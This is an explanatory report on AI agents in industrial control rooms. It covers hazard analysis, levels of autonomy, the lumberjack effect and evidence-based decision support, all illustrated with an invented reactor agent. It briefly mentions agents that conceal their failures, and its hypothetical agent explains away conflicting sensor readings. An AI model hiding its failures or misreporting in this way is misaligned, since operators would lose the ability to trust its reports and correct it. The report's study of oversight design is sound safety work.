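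| Operator radios the technician when readings disagree. | Agent reports the disagreement, and the operator decides whether to send the technician. | The agent explains the disagreement away and nobody goes to look. |
| Operator raises the feed to meet a production target. | Agent proposes a higher feed, and the operator approves or refuses. | The operator approves out of habit. |
| – | Operator tells the agent about maintenance, such as a sensor that needs cleaning. | Nobody tells it, and the agent relies on the sensor. |
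| – | Operator keeps track of what the agent is doing and intends to do. | The operator believes the agent is holding the cooling steady while it is cutting it. |
| – | Operator takes over if the agent fails. | The operator reacts late or overcorrects. |

Human Reliability Associates fill in the last column with SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. An analyst breaks a job into steps, asks how each could fail, such as by being skipped or done to the wrong object, and looks for conditions that make the failure more likely. Furniss extends the method by treating the agent as another worker. In his example, checking a reading and adjusting a valve goes from three steps to seven when an AI system is added.

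The extended version of SHERPA covers three kinds of failure. Some are errors by the AI, such as miscalculating or inventing facts. Furniss has heard of a system that searched incident data for patterns and returned hundreds of glass-related incidents, when the reports had only mentioned equipment with glass parts. Other failures come from how people and the AI interact, as when staff bypass a safeguard that gets in their way. The rest come from the design, which may give people a monitoring job that nobody could do. Furniss reports no trial of the extended method, so the evidence for its value comes from SHERPA's use with human workers.

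A step-by-step method can miss accidents in which each step looks correct by itself. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* used SHERPA alongside FRAM for this type of infusion equipment, and recommended analysing hazards across the whole clinical system. Kovesdi suggests System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how the parts of a system control one another. For example, reducing the cooling is correct when the reactor is getting colder, but dangerous when the sensor wrongly shows that it is. Teams can then test the divisions of work that remain after this analysis in a simulator, and measure operators' workload, situational awareness and performance.

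### What people still add in late 2026

Choosing how to divide the work requires an up-to-date view of what the operator contributes. Designers usually mention six human strengths, and AI is eroding some much faster than others.

Operators are losing some of their advantage over AI in knowledge of local conditions. An intensive care patient may need 10 to 20 infusions at once, and nurses decide which to give first based on the patient's condition and which lines are free. Furniss and colleagues doubt that anyone could turn this into a fixed ranking. AI systems have also done badly in unfamiliar conditions. Preston and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a system classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians until the researchers gave it images unlike those in its training data. But an agent built on a language model can pick up any local knowledge that staff have written down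 in years of shift logs and maintenance records. Operators' advantage is increasingly limited to what nobody records, including practices that staff are afraid to record.

Physical presence is a more lasting advantage for people. A nurse can see that the skin around a drip is becoming infected, and a technician can read a gauge that isn't connected to anything. Machines are making some progress with this kind of work, and one of the 22 projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed tested inspection drones in a working mine. Automation can also keep people from using this advantage. Preston and colleagues warn that autonomous equipment in intensive care could draw nurses away from the bedside.

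Independent information is valuable because a second opinion helps most when it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that researchers have repeatedly got better results by statistically combining human and AI judgements made independently. Poor design threatens people's independence more than AI progress does. For example, an operator who sees the reactor only through the agent's summary has no independent information about it, but a pressure gauge with its own wiring would provide some.

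People's advantage over machines is probably shrinking fastest in improvisation. Hollnagel and Dekker describe operating-theatre staff who had to relabel the channels and rearrange the windows of a new heart-bypass monitoring system before each operation to get a usable display. Machines that followed fixed rules couldn't improvise like this, but agents now write and revise their own plans. The nuclear review says that machines still can't exercise judgement and expertise, but it draws on literature going back to 1983, which includes many machines that couldn't plan at all. A designer shouldn't assume that an operator who is out of practice will improvise better than a current agent. The operator's more lasting advantage is being able to do things the agent has no tool for, such as sending someone to close a valve by hand.

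Value judgements differ in how much they depend on prediction. A nurse may use a drip site with early signs of infection because delaying an urgent drug would be worse, and AI is getting better at predicting both harms. But better prediction doesn't settle how much risk to workers is acceptable for the sake of a batch of product. Nearly all the papers in the nuclear review favour having a person alone decide when the risk is high, but this agreement doesn't show that people make better decisions.

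Accountability doesn't diminish as AI becomes more capable, because it isn't a skill. Preston and colleagues warn that hazards can go unnoticed when nobody is clearly responsible for a system. However, the accountable person doesn't have to be the operator. A plant manager can be accountable for an automatic trip that no one supervises from minute to minute. The need for accountability is therefore a good reason to name a responsible person, but it does little to justify having someone monitor the system constantly.

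### Whether people and AI do better together

If people and AI have different strengths, the two together should do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the combination. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in units of their standard deviation.

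On average, combinations of people and AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured result would therefore, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research team found both patterns using the same set-up. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the combination 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time and the combination 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better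 at telling when to trust the AI.

AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so more tasks now resemble the hotel reviews. In over 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many companies plan to supervise agents in the same way, but the finding is evidence against doing so for tasks that the AI already does better than people.

It counts for less in a control room, where the operator is there mainly to handle rare failures. The experiments measured average performance, mostly on short decision tasks. An operator who makes a thousand ordinary decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if that operator prevents one explosion, and these averages can't show whether operators do. The results also varied widely between experiments. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their combined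 result was a small gain (g = 0.22), but it was so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss. So hardly anyone has tested the kind of division that Roth and colleagues' procedure is meant to produce.

Berger and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were never told which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants got this feedback. People and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone with feedback (g = 0.12) and to do worse without it (g = −0.17), though neither effect was clearly different from zero.

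The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and an uncertain gain with it (g = 0.30). An explanation may mislead people until they can check it against the actual outcome. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so another difference between them could explain the pattern.

Even if feedback does help, a reactor gives operators little feedback they can learn from. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn poorly when feedback is delayed or noisy. Cooling decisions take time to show their effects, and for months the agent appears to be right every time. Operators would have to see its mistakes in a simulator.

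Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge reports a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

### When to take the person out

These findings support removing people from some tasks altogether. If an agent does a task better alone and the operator has no extra information, requiring the operator's approval adds delay and some wrong corrections, and may leave the operator to take the blame.

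A more ambitious argument is that all human oversight is temporary. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. As developers get better at it, the argument goes, supervisors will find fewer mistakes to catch, and eventually they will introduce more mistakes than they catch.

One reply is that the invented reactor agent pursued the right goal but failed because its temperature reading was false. Defenders of the argument can answer that a more capable agent would have detected the error by comparing the temperature with the pressure. That may well be true, and a plant can test it by feeding false readings to agents and operators in a simulator. If agents do better, the operator needn't check for that fault, but the plant would need further tests before removing the operator from other tasks.

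It is harder to establish that an agent is aligned. Some agents have concealed their failures, so months of reassuring summaries from an agent are poor evidence of its alignment. Something independent has to check the agent, though for many hazards this could be an instrument or a separate automatic system instead of a person. An agent also can't be aligned with both a production manager who wants more feed and an operator who wants more margin until somebody decides which takes priority. Better alignment strengthens the case for automating more tasks, but the plant would still need independent checks and someone to set the goals.

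The nuclear review asks two questions about any function: whether safety requires complete automation, and whether complete automation is achievable. The answer to both is seldom yes. Bainbridge gives more specific guidance, based mainly on time and the cost of stopping:

- If shutting down is simple and cheap, the process should shut itself down.
- If a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.
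- If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down.

Physical processes can sometimes keep a plant safe without action by a person or an agent. When a steam-generator tube bursts in a nuclear plant, the reactor normally trips automatically, with the operator as backup. The operator then isolates the damaged generator, and the review suggests that automation could take over some of those steps. Natural circulation can carry cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling it, though it can fail if a maintenance worker has left the wrong valve closed. The owners of a chemical plant could apply the same idea by keeping so little unreacted material in the vessel that the reaction can't overheat it.

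Full automation is the better design for the invented reactor's emergency trip. The trip should be a simple system with its own temperature and pressure sensors, so that one fouled sensor can't give both the trip and the agent a false reading. The agent can make the small cooling adjustments within fixed limits, though the designer still has to choose its degree of autonomy. The operator decides on feed increases and sends the technician when instruments disagree. But the operator can judge a suspicious reading only by knowing how the reactor normally responds to cooling. That requires taking a regular part in adjusting the cooling, even though dividing the work by ability alone would have given the whole task to the agent.

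## Choosing the agent's autonomy and predicting its effect on situational awareness

Once the hypothetical reactor agent has been assigned the small cooling adjustments, the designer still has to decide how freely it may make them. It could suggest a valve position and wait for the operator, move the valve and report this afterwards, or do something in between. The same software and instruments can support any of these options. The choice affects how much the operator will know about the reactor when the agent goes wrong.

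### Three ways to describe autonomy

The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. They listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the simplified wording that researchers commonly use, the computer:

1. offers no help
2. offers a full set of options
3. narrows the options to a few
4. recommends one
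5. carries out its recommendation if the person approves
6. carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time
7. carries it out and then tells the person
8. carries it out and tells the person only if asked
9. carries it out and tells the person only if the computer decides to
10. decides and acts without regard to the person

The step from level five to level six is bigger than it looks because it changes what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is busy on the phone, the computer waits at level five but acts at level six. The runway assistant that Kirwan examined works at level six, because it applies its new sequence if the controller does nothing.

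Sheridan and Verplank's ladder describes a single decision, but automation also does a lot of work before and after decisions. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Hospital software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and run the pump that delivers the drug. A hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to the doctor.

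Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe autonomy by the role it leaves to the user:

- An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can edit its plan or take over its part at any time.
- A *consultant* gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads the work. The consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take direct control.
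- An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
- An *observer* can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but nothing else.

Feng and colleagues use "operator" for only one of the five roles a user can have, but the operator of a plant remains responsible for the process in all five. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the agent's capacity to act and depends largely on its tools. An agent that can read the reactor's instruments but can't move anything has little agency, even if it never consults anyone.

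The invented reactor agent has a different place on each scale for each of its tasks:

| Task | Sheridan and Verplank's ladder | Stages the agent handles | The plant operator's role in Feng's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cooling adjustments | Level 7: acts, then reports | All four | Nearly an observer, but able to take over the valve |
| Feed increases | Level 5: acts if the operator approves | All four, except that the operator makes the final choice | Approver |
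| Temperature and pressure readings that disagree | Level 4: recommends a check | Acquires and analyses the information | Collaborator, who decides whether to send the technician |

A supplier who describes this agent as "level four" has therefore told the plant very little. The stages are the most helpful of the three descriptions for understanding the invented accident. The agent made its mistake when it analysed the temperature reading. Because it also chose and carried out the cooling changes, no person checked the analysis before the valve moved.

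### Endsley's experiments

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an early test of how autonomy affects situational awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and their control over the decisions varied by condition. When the system failed, participants who had relied on automation had lower situational awareness and took longer to decide. These effects were smaller for participants who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that participants had shifted from working out decisions themselves to passively taking in the system's. The result encouraged designers to think that a medium level of automation would provide most of the benefits with few drawbacks.

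Endsley and Kaber (1999) reported a later, more complicated experiment in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), an earlier account for process-safety engineers, describes the task. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. Participants received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for boxes that reached the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate them all, so participants needed a strategy.

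Thirty university students each completed four ten-minute trials. The experiment compared ten levels of automation, which divided four functions between the person and the computer: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. In two trials, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about the boxes.

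While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer generated options together. After a failure, they were slowest to recover if they had been queuing boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and so overlooked the failure. This slow recovery occurred at the third and eighth of the ten levels of automation, so recovery did not get steadily worse as automation increased.

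The awareness results contradicted those of 1995. Students understood the priorities and progress of their tasks better at the levels where they did not have to select the strategy alone, including full automation. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that students had more to do at the other levels, so they had less time to look at the boxes.

That explanation is plausible for a ten-minute trial with nothing else to do. Students had little time to get bored and could give their spare attention to the screen. Endsley wrote in 2024 that high automation can improve awareness by freeing people's attention, but that the benefit disappears when they have other tasks. The reactor operator has phone calls and permits to handle, and would probably give the freed attention to those.

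### The lumberjack effect

By 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey had combined 18 such experiments to test what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". The idea is that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and makes it worse when the automation fails.

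Onnasch's team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. A condition ranked higher if the machine handled a stage more fully or also handled a later stage. The team then ranked the same conditions by their results. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team counted two conditions as tied unless their results differed by a statistically significant amount.

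To compare the two rankings, the team used a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every possible pair of conditions. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders, then without ties

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

In a hypothetical trial, operators who have been running a reactor manually take 40 seconds to stabilise it after a fault. Those who had an advisory agent take 70 seconds once it fails, and those who had an agent that acted by itself take 60. Performance is worse with either agent than with manual work, so two pairs rank autonomy and performance in opposite orders. Performance is better with the acting agent than with the advisory agent, so one pair ranks them in the same order. This gives τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. If recovery had been slowest with the acting agent, τ would have been −1.

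Tau measures how consistently two rankings agree, not how large the differences are. It would still be −0.33 if the operators with the advisory agent had needed 70 minutes. An average tau of −0.34 therefore doesn't mean that performance fell by 34 percent.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
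| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three averages differed significantly from zero in the predicted direction, and the fourth was borderline. Nine experiments measured performance both before and after a failure. In eight, more automation had a more favourable relationship with routine performance than with performance after failure, and the ninth found no relationship with either. This consistency is better evidence for the trade-off than the average of −0.34, because only five of the nine found that more automation clearly worsened performance after failure.

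The evidence on awareness is weaker. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two, including the coloured-box experiment. The team also counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. People can follow wrong advice for other reasons, so the −0.29 partly reflects errors rather than what participants knew.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that a medium degree of automation is best. The team found no threshold below which automation brought benefits without added risk. Each increase seemed to add some risk of poor performance after a failure.

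In six experiments, the automation analysed information in the less automated conditions and chose actions in the more automated ones. Across these experiments, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch's team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once the machine chooses for them.

One proposed explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, much as people remember information better when they have produced it themselves (the generation effect). An operator who decides how far to open the cooling valve has to think about what the reactor is doing and how it will respond, while one who watches the agent do it does not. Another, simpler reason is that making the choice gives the operator a chance to notice a wrong analysis before anything happens.

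However, the figure of −0.90 depends on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, with τ values of −0.82 and −1. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, and Onnasch and Manzey co-wrote both studies and the meta-analysis. One of the two, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three automated aids with manual control of a simulated process. The meta-analysis team also looked for this boundary only after seeing the main results, which makes it more likely to be a coincidence.

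Another reason for caution is that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The averages also gave every experiment equal weight regardless of size. Because the team treated non-significant differences as ties, small experiments could easily appear to show no effect. The team found no sign that expertise, the number of tasks or the display changed the results, but had too few experiments to rule it out. The boundary between analysing and choosing is a sensible place for a designer to be careful, but −0.90 is not a measurement of how much harm crossing it does.

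### A contrary result from nuclear operators

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with eight crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. The crews used a computer system that guided them through written procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest being manual work.

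The crews spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve excess pressure, and one valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use. Each time, the crew had to close a backup valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how fast or how well they dealt with these faults, or on their workload, but their situational awareness scores were higher with more automation.

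Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined older experiments. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* reports a French simulator study in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a fault. This study is a weaker test because most of its participants were engineers who worked alone. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for operators who had fallen out of the loop and had experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

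Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The stuck valve was a fault in the plant, and the procedure system kept working. A helpful system could well make such a fault easier to handle. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't reveal a trade-off between routine and failure performance. And with only eight crews, it might have missed a real effect.

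Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure, a questionnaire in which operators reported how important various readings had been. They argued that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, the operators' own ratings suggested that out-of-the-loop problems increased with automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those ratings little weight.

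In a 2024 commentary, Endsley disagreed with Wickens about the valve, which she thought was representative of many real automation failures, but accepted his other criticisms. She added that crews would have expected trouble after the first of their four scenarios. They also completed the questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. As evidence from outside the laboratory, she cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58 percent of them as problems of awareness or of being out of the loop. These cases show that the problem happens to professionals, but they can't show that it becomes more common with more automation, because the list doesn't include flights on which nothing went wrong.

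Skraaning and Jamieson replied in a rejoinder the same year. They had added two scenarios to the analysis and again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, at 94 percent. They also denied that the task was predictable, since the valve problem came back under different disturbances and some crews never found the solution. They suggested that the operators' ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the automation. They thought it unfair to demand a strict measure of awareness when the 2014 meta-analysis had counted errors.

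The larger analysis mostly answers the complaint about the number of crews, though it doesn't address the fact that the automation kept working. The experiment is good evidence that skilled crews can use more automation without becoming worse at handling plant faults, but it shows little about what they would do if the procedure system gave them a wrong instruction. For the invented reactor, the experiment is relevant to a leaking cooling pipe but not to an agent that misreads a sensor.

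Other realistic experiments don't settle the matter. Jamieson and Skraaning list four by other teams, and none of the three that measured awareness found that it fell with more automation. Endsley responds that one of these had only six participants and another only three per condition, and that their results leaned towards the lumberjack effect without reaching significance. A third tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with an aid for predicting conflicts between aircraft. They did better with the aid in normal conditions. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but the difference wasn't significant.

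Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, also used a more complex control task than most laboratory studies do. Workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But Balfe et al. thought a middle level might provide much of the benefit at lower cost. A disruption to the work differs from a failure of the automation, so this study doesn't settle the question on which Wickens disagreed with Jamieson and Skraaning.

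### Whether levels help a designer

Besides doubting the lumberjack effect, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) question in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* whether scales of automation help people design complex systems at all. Their most telling evidence comes from a failed attempt to use such a scale. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six realistic simulator scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from records of the automatic devices involved, how long these had been active and how often operators had taken over from them manually. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any level for a given scenario. Scenarios with more automation also involved different work, so the researchers couldn't separate the level of automation from the work.

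The 2014 meta-analysis has a related weakness. Its method can rank one system above another only if the first does at least as much at every stage. Suppose one reactor agent analyses every instrument but never moves a valve, while a simple controller moves a valve according to one temperature reading and analyses nothing else. The method can't establish which has the higher degree of automation. Designers often face choices like this, but none of the 18 experiments included one.

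Feng and colleagues' scheme has a different problem. They propose to measure an agent's autonomy by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then adding more and more help from a user until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone belongs to the observer level. This measures how much help the agent needs, although their main argument is that autonomy is a choice and not a result of capability. It also leaves out what the user needs. The reactor agent might pass every test alone while its operator gradually lost the ability to run the reactor.

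The scales are still useful as a vocabulary. Designers can use them to specify who chooses the valve position and what happens if the operator doesn't respond, which a phrase like "human in the loop" can leave unstated. But it is a mistake to give a whole agent one number and expect it to predict how the operator will perform.

### Setting autonomy task by task

A designer can use the scales and the experiments together in the following procedure. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind it, but not the whole sequence.

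1. Take one task in one situation, such as adjusting the cooling during normal running. Treat start-up separately.
2. Write down who acquires the information, who analyses it, who chooses the action and who carries it out.
3. Suppose the agent's analysis is wrong and nobody notices. Estimate how long it would take for harm to occur, and whether anyone could undo the agent's action.
4. Remove any tools that the agent doesn't need for the task, and put limits on the others.
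5. Ask whether the operator will ever have to do this task without the agent. If so, let the operator go on choosing actions often enough to stay familiar with the process.
6. Decide where the agent must stop and wait for a person.
7. Compare the design with a less automated one in a simulator. Try both with the agent working, with the agent switched off without warning, and with the agent running on false information.
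8. Repeat the procedure when the supplier changes the model or its tools, or when the plant changes the work.

The third and fourth steps draw on *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a design proposal for regulated organisations such as public authorities. Safin and Balta argue that developers have to set autonomy and agency together. An agent that acts without supervision has fewer chances of being corrected, so it should have less power to do damage. In one of their examples, an agent that constantly scans new legislation and writes briefings can work almost alone because it can't change any official record.

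They also point out that who authorised an action doesn't affect whether it can be undone. An overheated batch can't be recovered even if an operator approved the action that overheated it. An agent in an office can save its work as a draft for someone to check. An agent controlling a plant's cooling water can't do that, but the designer can make it move the valve in small steps and wait for the reactor to respond to each one.

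For the sixth step, Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation. The agent always stops at a checkpoint, however confident it is. With escalation, it decides when it needs help, for example because two inputs contradict each other. Escalation interrupts people less, but it works only if the agent detects the problem. The invented agent considered the reactor stable and would not have escalated. A fixed rule that it must stop cutting the cooling whenever pressure and temperature disagree would have worked without relying on the agent's judgement.

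For the reactor, the procedure gives a different level of autonomy for each task. The agent can make small cooling corrections within a narrow band and report them afterwards, because each correction has little effect and the independent trip protects the vessel. For larger cooling changes, the agent can gather and analyse the readings, but the operator chooses the valve position. The operator would have to make these changes by hand if the agent failed. When instruments disagree, the agent reports both readings without choosing between them. The plant could also vary the agent's autonomy during a shift, which would give the operator more regular practice.

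A designer can compare the cost of reserving larger cooling changes for the operator with the expected cost of failure. Suppose that letting the agent make these changes alone would save €40,000 a year, but that it would make a serious mistake about once in 20 years. Each time, an out-of-practice operator's slower recovery would add €1 million to the damage. The expected extra loss is €1 million divided by 20, or €50,000 a year, which is more than the saving, so the operator should keep the task. If a better trip system limited the extra damage to €200,000, the expected loss would fall to €10,000 a year and the agent could take over.

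These figures are all invented, and a real plant would struggle to find the middle one. Months of good performance can't establish that an agent fails only once in 20 years, especially if its supplier updates it every few weeks. Injuries and deaths don't belong in this calculation. The designer has to reduce those risks to an acceptable level before comparing the savings.

### How far the older evidence applies to agents

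These findings concern people, and operators' attention and memory work the same way whatever software the plant installs, so the direction of the lumberjack effect is a reasonable starting assumption for AI agents. The coefficients are not a reasonable basis for assuming its size, because they describe rankings in a small number of experiments with older machines.

Agents also fail differently from the automation in the older studies. The meta-analysis measured performance after the automation had broken down completely and participants had to resume the task by hand. The reactor agent keeps running when it fails, so its operator has to notice the failure before taking over. The older results may therefore underestimate the danger.

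Researchers in the 2024 exchange found the same gap in work on conventional automation. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that experiments mostly use simple failures, while real accidents often involve automation that hides a faulty component or behaves correctly on bad information. Loft, another contributor, admitted that failures in most experiments, including his own, occur at random, so participants can't learn when to expect them. Operators of real systems do learn this. A reactor operator might discover that the agent performs poorly after maintenance, but the agent's next update could make that knowledge out of date.

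The boundary between analysing and choosing is also harder to locate in an agent. In the older experiments, the researchers fixed in advance which stages the machine handled. Unless the designer blocks its access to the valve, an agent with a diagnostic tool might go from investigating a reading to correcting it within one task. The operator may also approve a plan and leave the agent to choose the twenty actions that carry it out. Approving the plan is a choice, but it may not require the detailed thinking about the reactor that, on Onnasch's explanation, keeps people aware.

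More capable agents could weaken the case for keeping the choice with the operator, because they may make fewer mistakes and, as Feng and colleagues accept, a user's involvement can sometimes make the result worse. But Bainbridge warned that operators also get less practice as the machine improves. Neither Feng and colleagues' framework nor Safin and Balta's includes an experiment on what operators know, or how well they recover, at different levels of an agent's autonomy. A plant would get that evidence about its own operators from the comparison in the seventh step. The most informative trial would be the one in which the agent keeps running on a false reading.

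## Giving the operator an active part while the agent works

The operator of the invented reactor now chooses the larger cooling changes, decides on feed increases and sends out the technician. These decisions may come only a few times a shift, and between them the operator could still end up only watching. Designers can give the operator more to do in four main ways. The operator can make decisions for which the agent only supplies evidence, direct the agent by setting goals and limits, take tasks back for a while, or work on a task with the agent.

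### The operator decides and the agent supplies evidence

Most decision aids recommend an answer and then justify it, so the person starts from the answer and looks for reasons to reject it. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The person picks a hypothesis, and the machine shows the evidence for and against it. The machine may also filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any of them.

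Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such an aid around a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x,

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

The top of the fraction is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose pressure rises while the displayed temperature stays flat in 60 percent of hours when the reactor's sensor is fouled, but in 3 percent of other hours. The ratio is 20, which gives a weight of 1.3 in base-10 logarithms. Unusually low use of cooling water, with a ratio of 5, adds another 0.7. The total weight of 2 multiplies the odds of a fouled sensor by 100. If the odds started at 1 to 1,000, they are now 1 to 10, which is a good reason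 to send the technician but far from proof.

Adding the weights like this assumes, as Le and colleagues' model did, that the observations are independent. They aren't independent in the reactor, because low cooling is one cause of rising pressure, so the sum overstates the strength of the evidence.

Le and colleagues tested the aid on 302 members of the public, who judged whether each of twelve houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. People who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it agreed with the model in 74 percent of the cases it got wrong. People who saw the evidence for all three prices and no recommendation agreed in 53 percent, but they also disagreed with the model more often when it was right, in 24 percent of cases compared with 18 percent for the other group. Both groups took about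 18 minutes.

Testing evaluative support with a model that is wrong half the time makes it look more useful than it would be with a better model. If people's rates of agreement stayed the same, the extra rejections of right answers would outnumber the avoided mistakes once the model was right more than about 76 percent of the time. Evaluative support is therefore a poor choice for routine cooling corrections, which a good agent nearly always gets right. It makes more sense where accepting a wrong answer is far worse than rejecting a right one, such as when deciding whether to believe a temperature reading.

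The evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence suggested a medium price and participants chose medium, but the right answer was high. In the reactor, some of the agent's evidence would come from the fouled sensor, so the agent has to name the instrument that each piece of evidence came from.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tried a related idea on 32 airline pilots, who had to pick another airport when a simulated flight ran into trouble. All of them had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information. The versions differed in what the system added to it:

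- One group got up to three recommended airports once the emergency began.
- Another got no recommendations, but had the table throughout the flight, with possible problems such as a wet runway highlighted. These pilots could work out in advance where they would go.
- A third had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.
- The last had only the plain table, and only in the emergency.

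On one flight, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The system recommended Hanover but did not account for other aircraft diverting there for the same reason. Six of the eight pilots given only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with four of eight given continuous support, three of eight given both, and one of eight without AI. Only the recommendation-only group differed significantly from the group without AI, and groups of eight are too small to rank the three AI versions. The experiment is decent evidence that a recommendation can stop professionals from thinking of something they would otherwise have considered, but much weaker evidence that continuous support prevents this.

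The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red, and pilots who considered these runways harmless still found the colour hard to ignore.

Continuous support didn't slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, all three AI groups decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than the group with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a borderline result (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues think this was because many of them had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their choice. This preparation helped less when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing.

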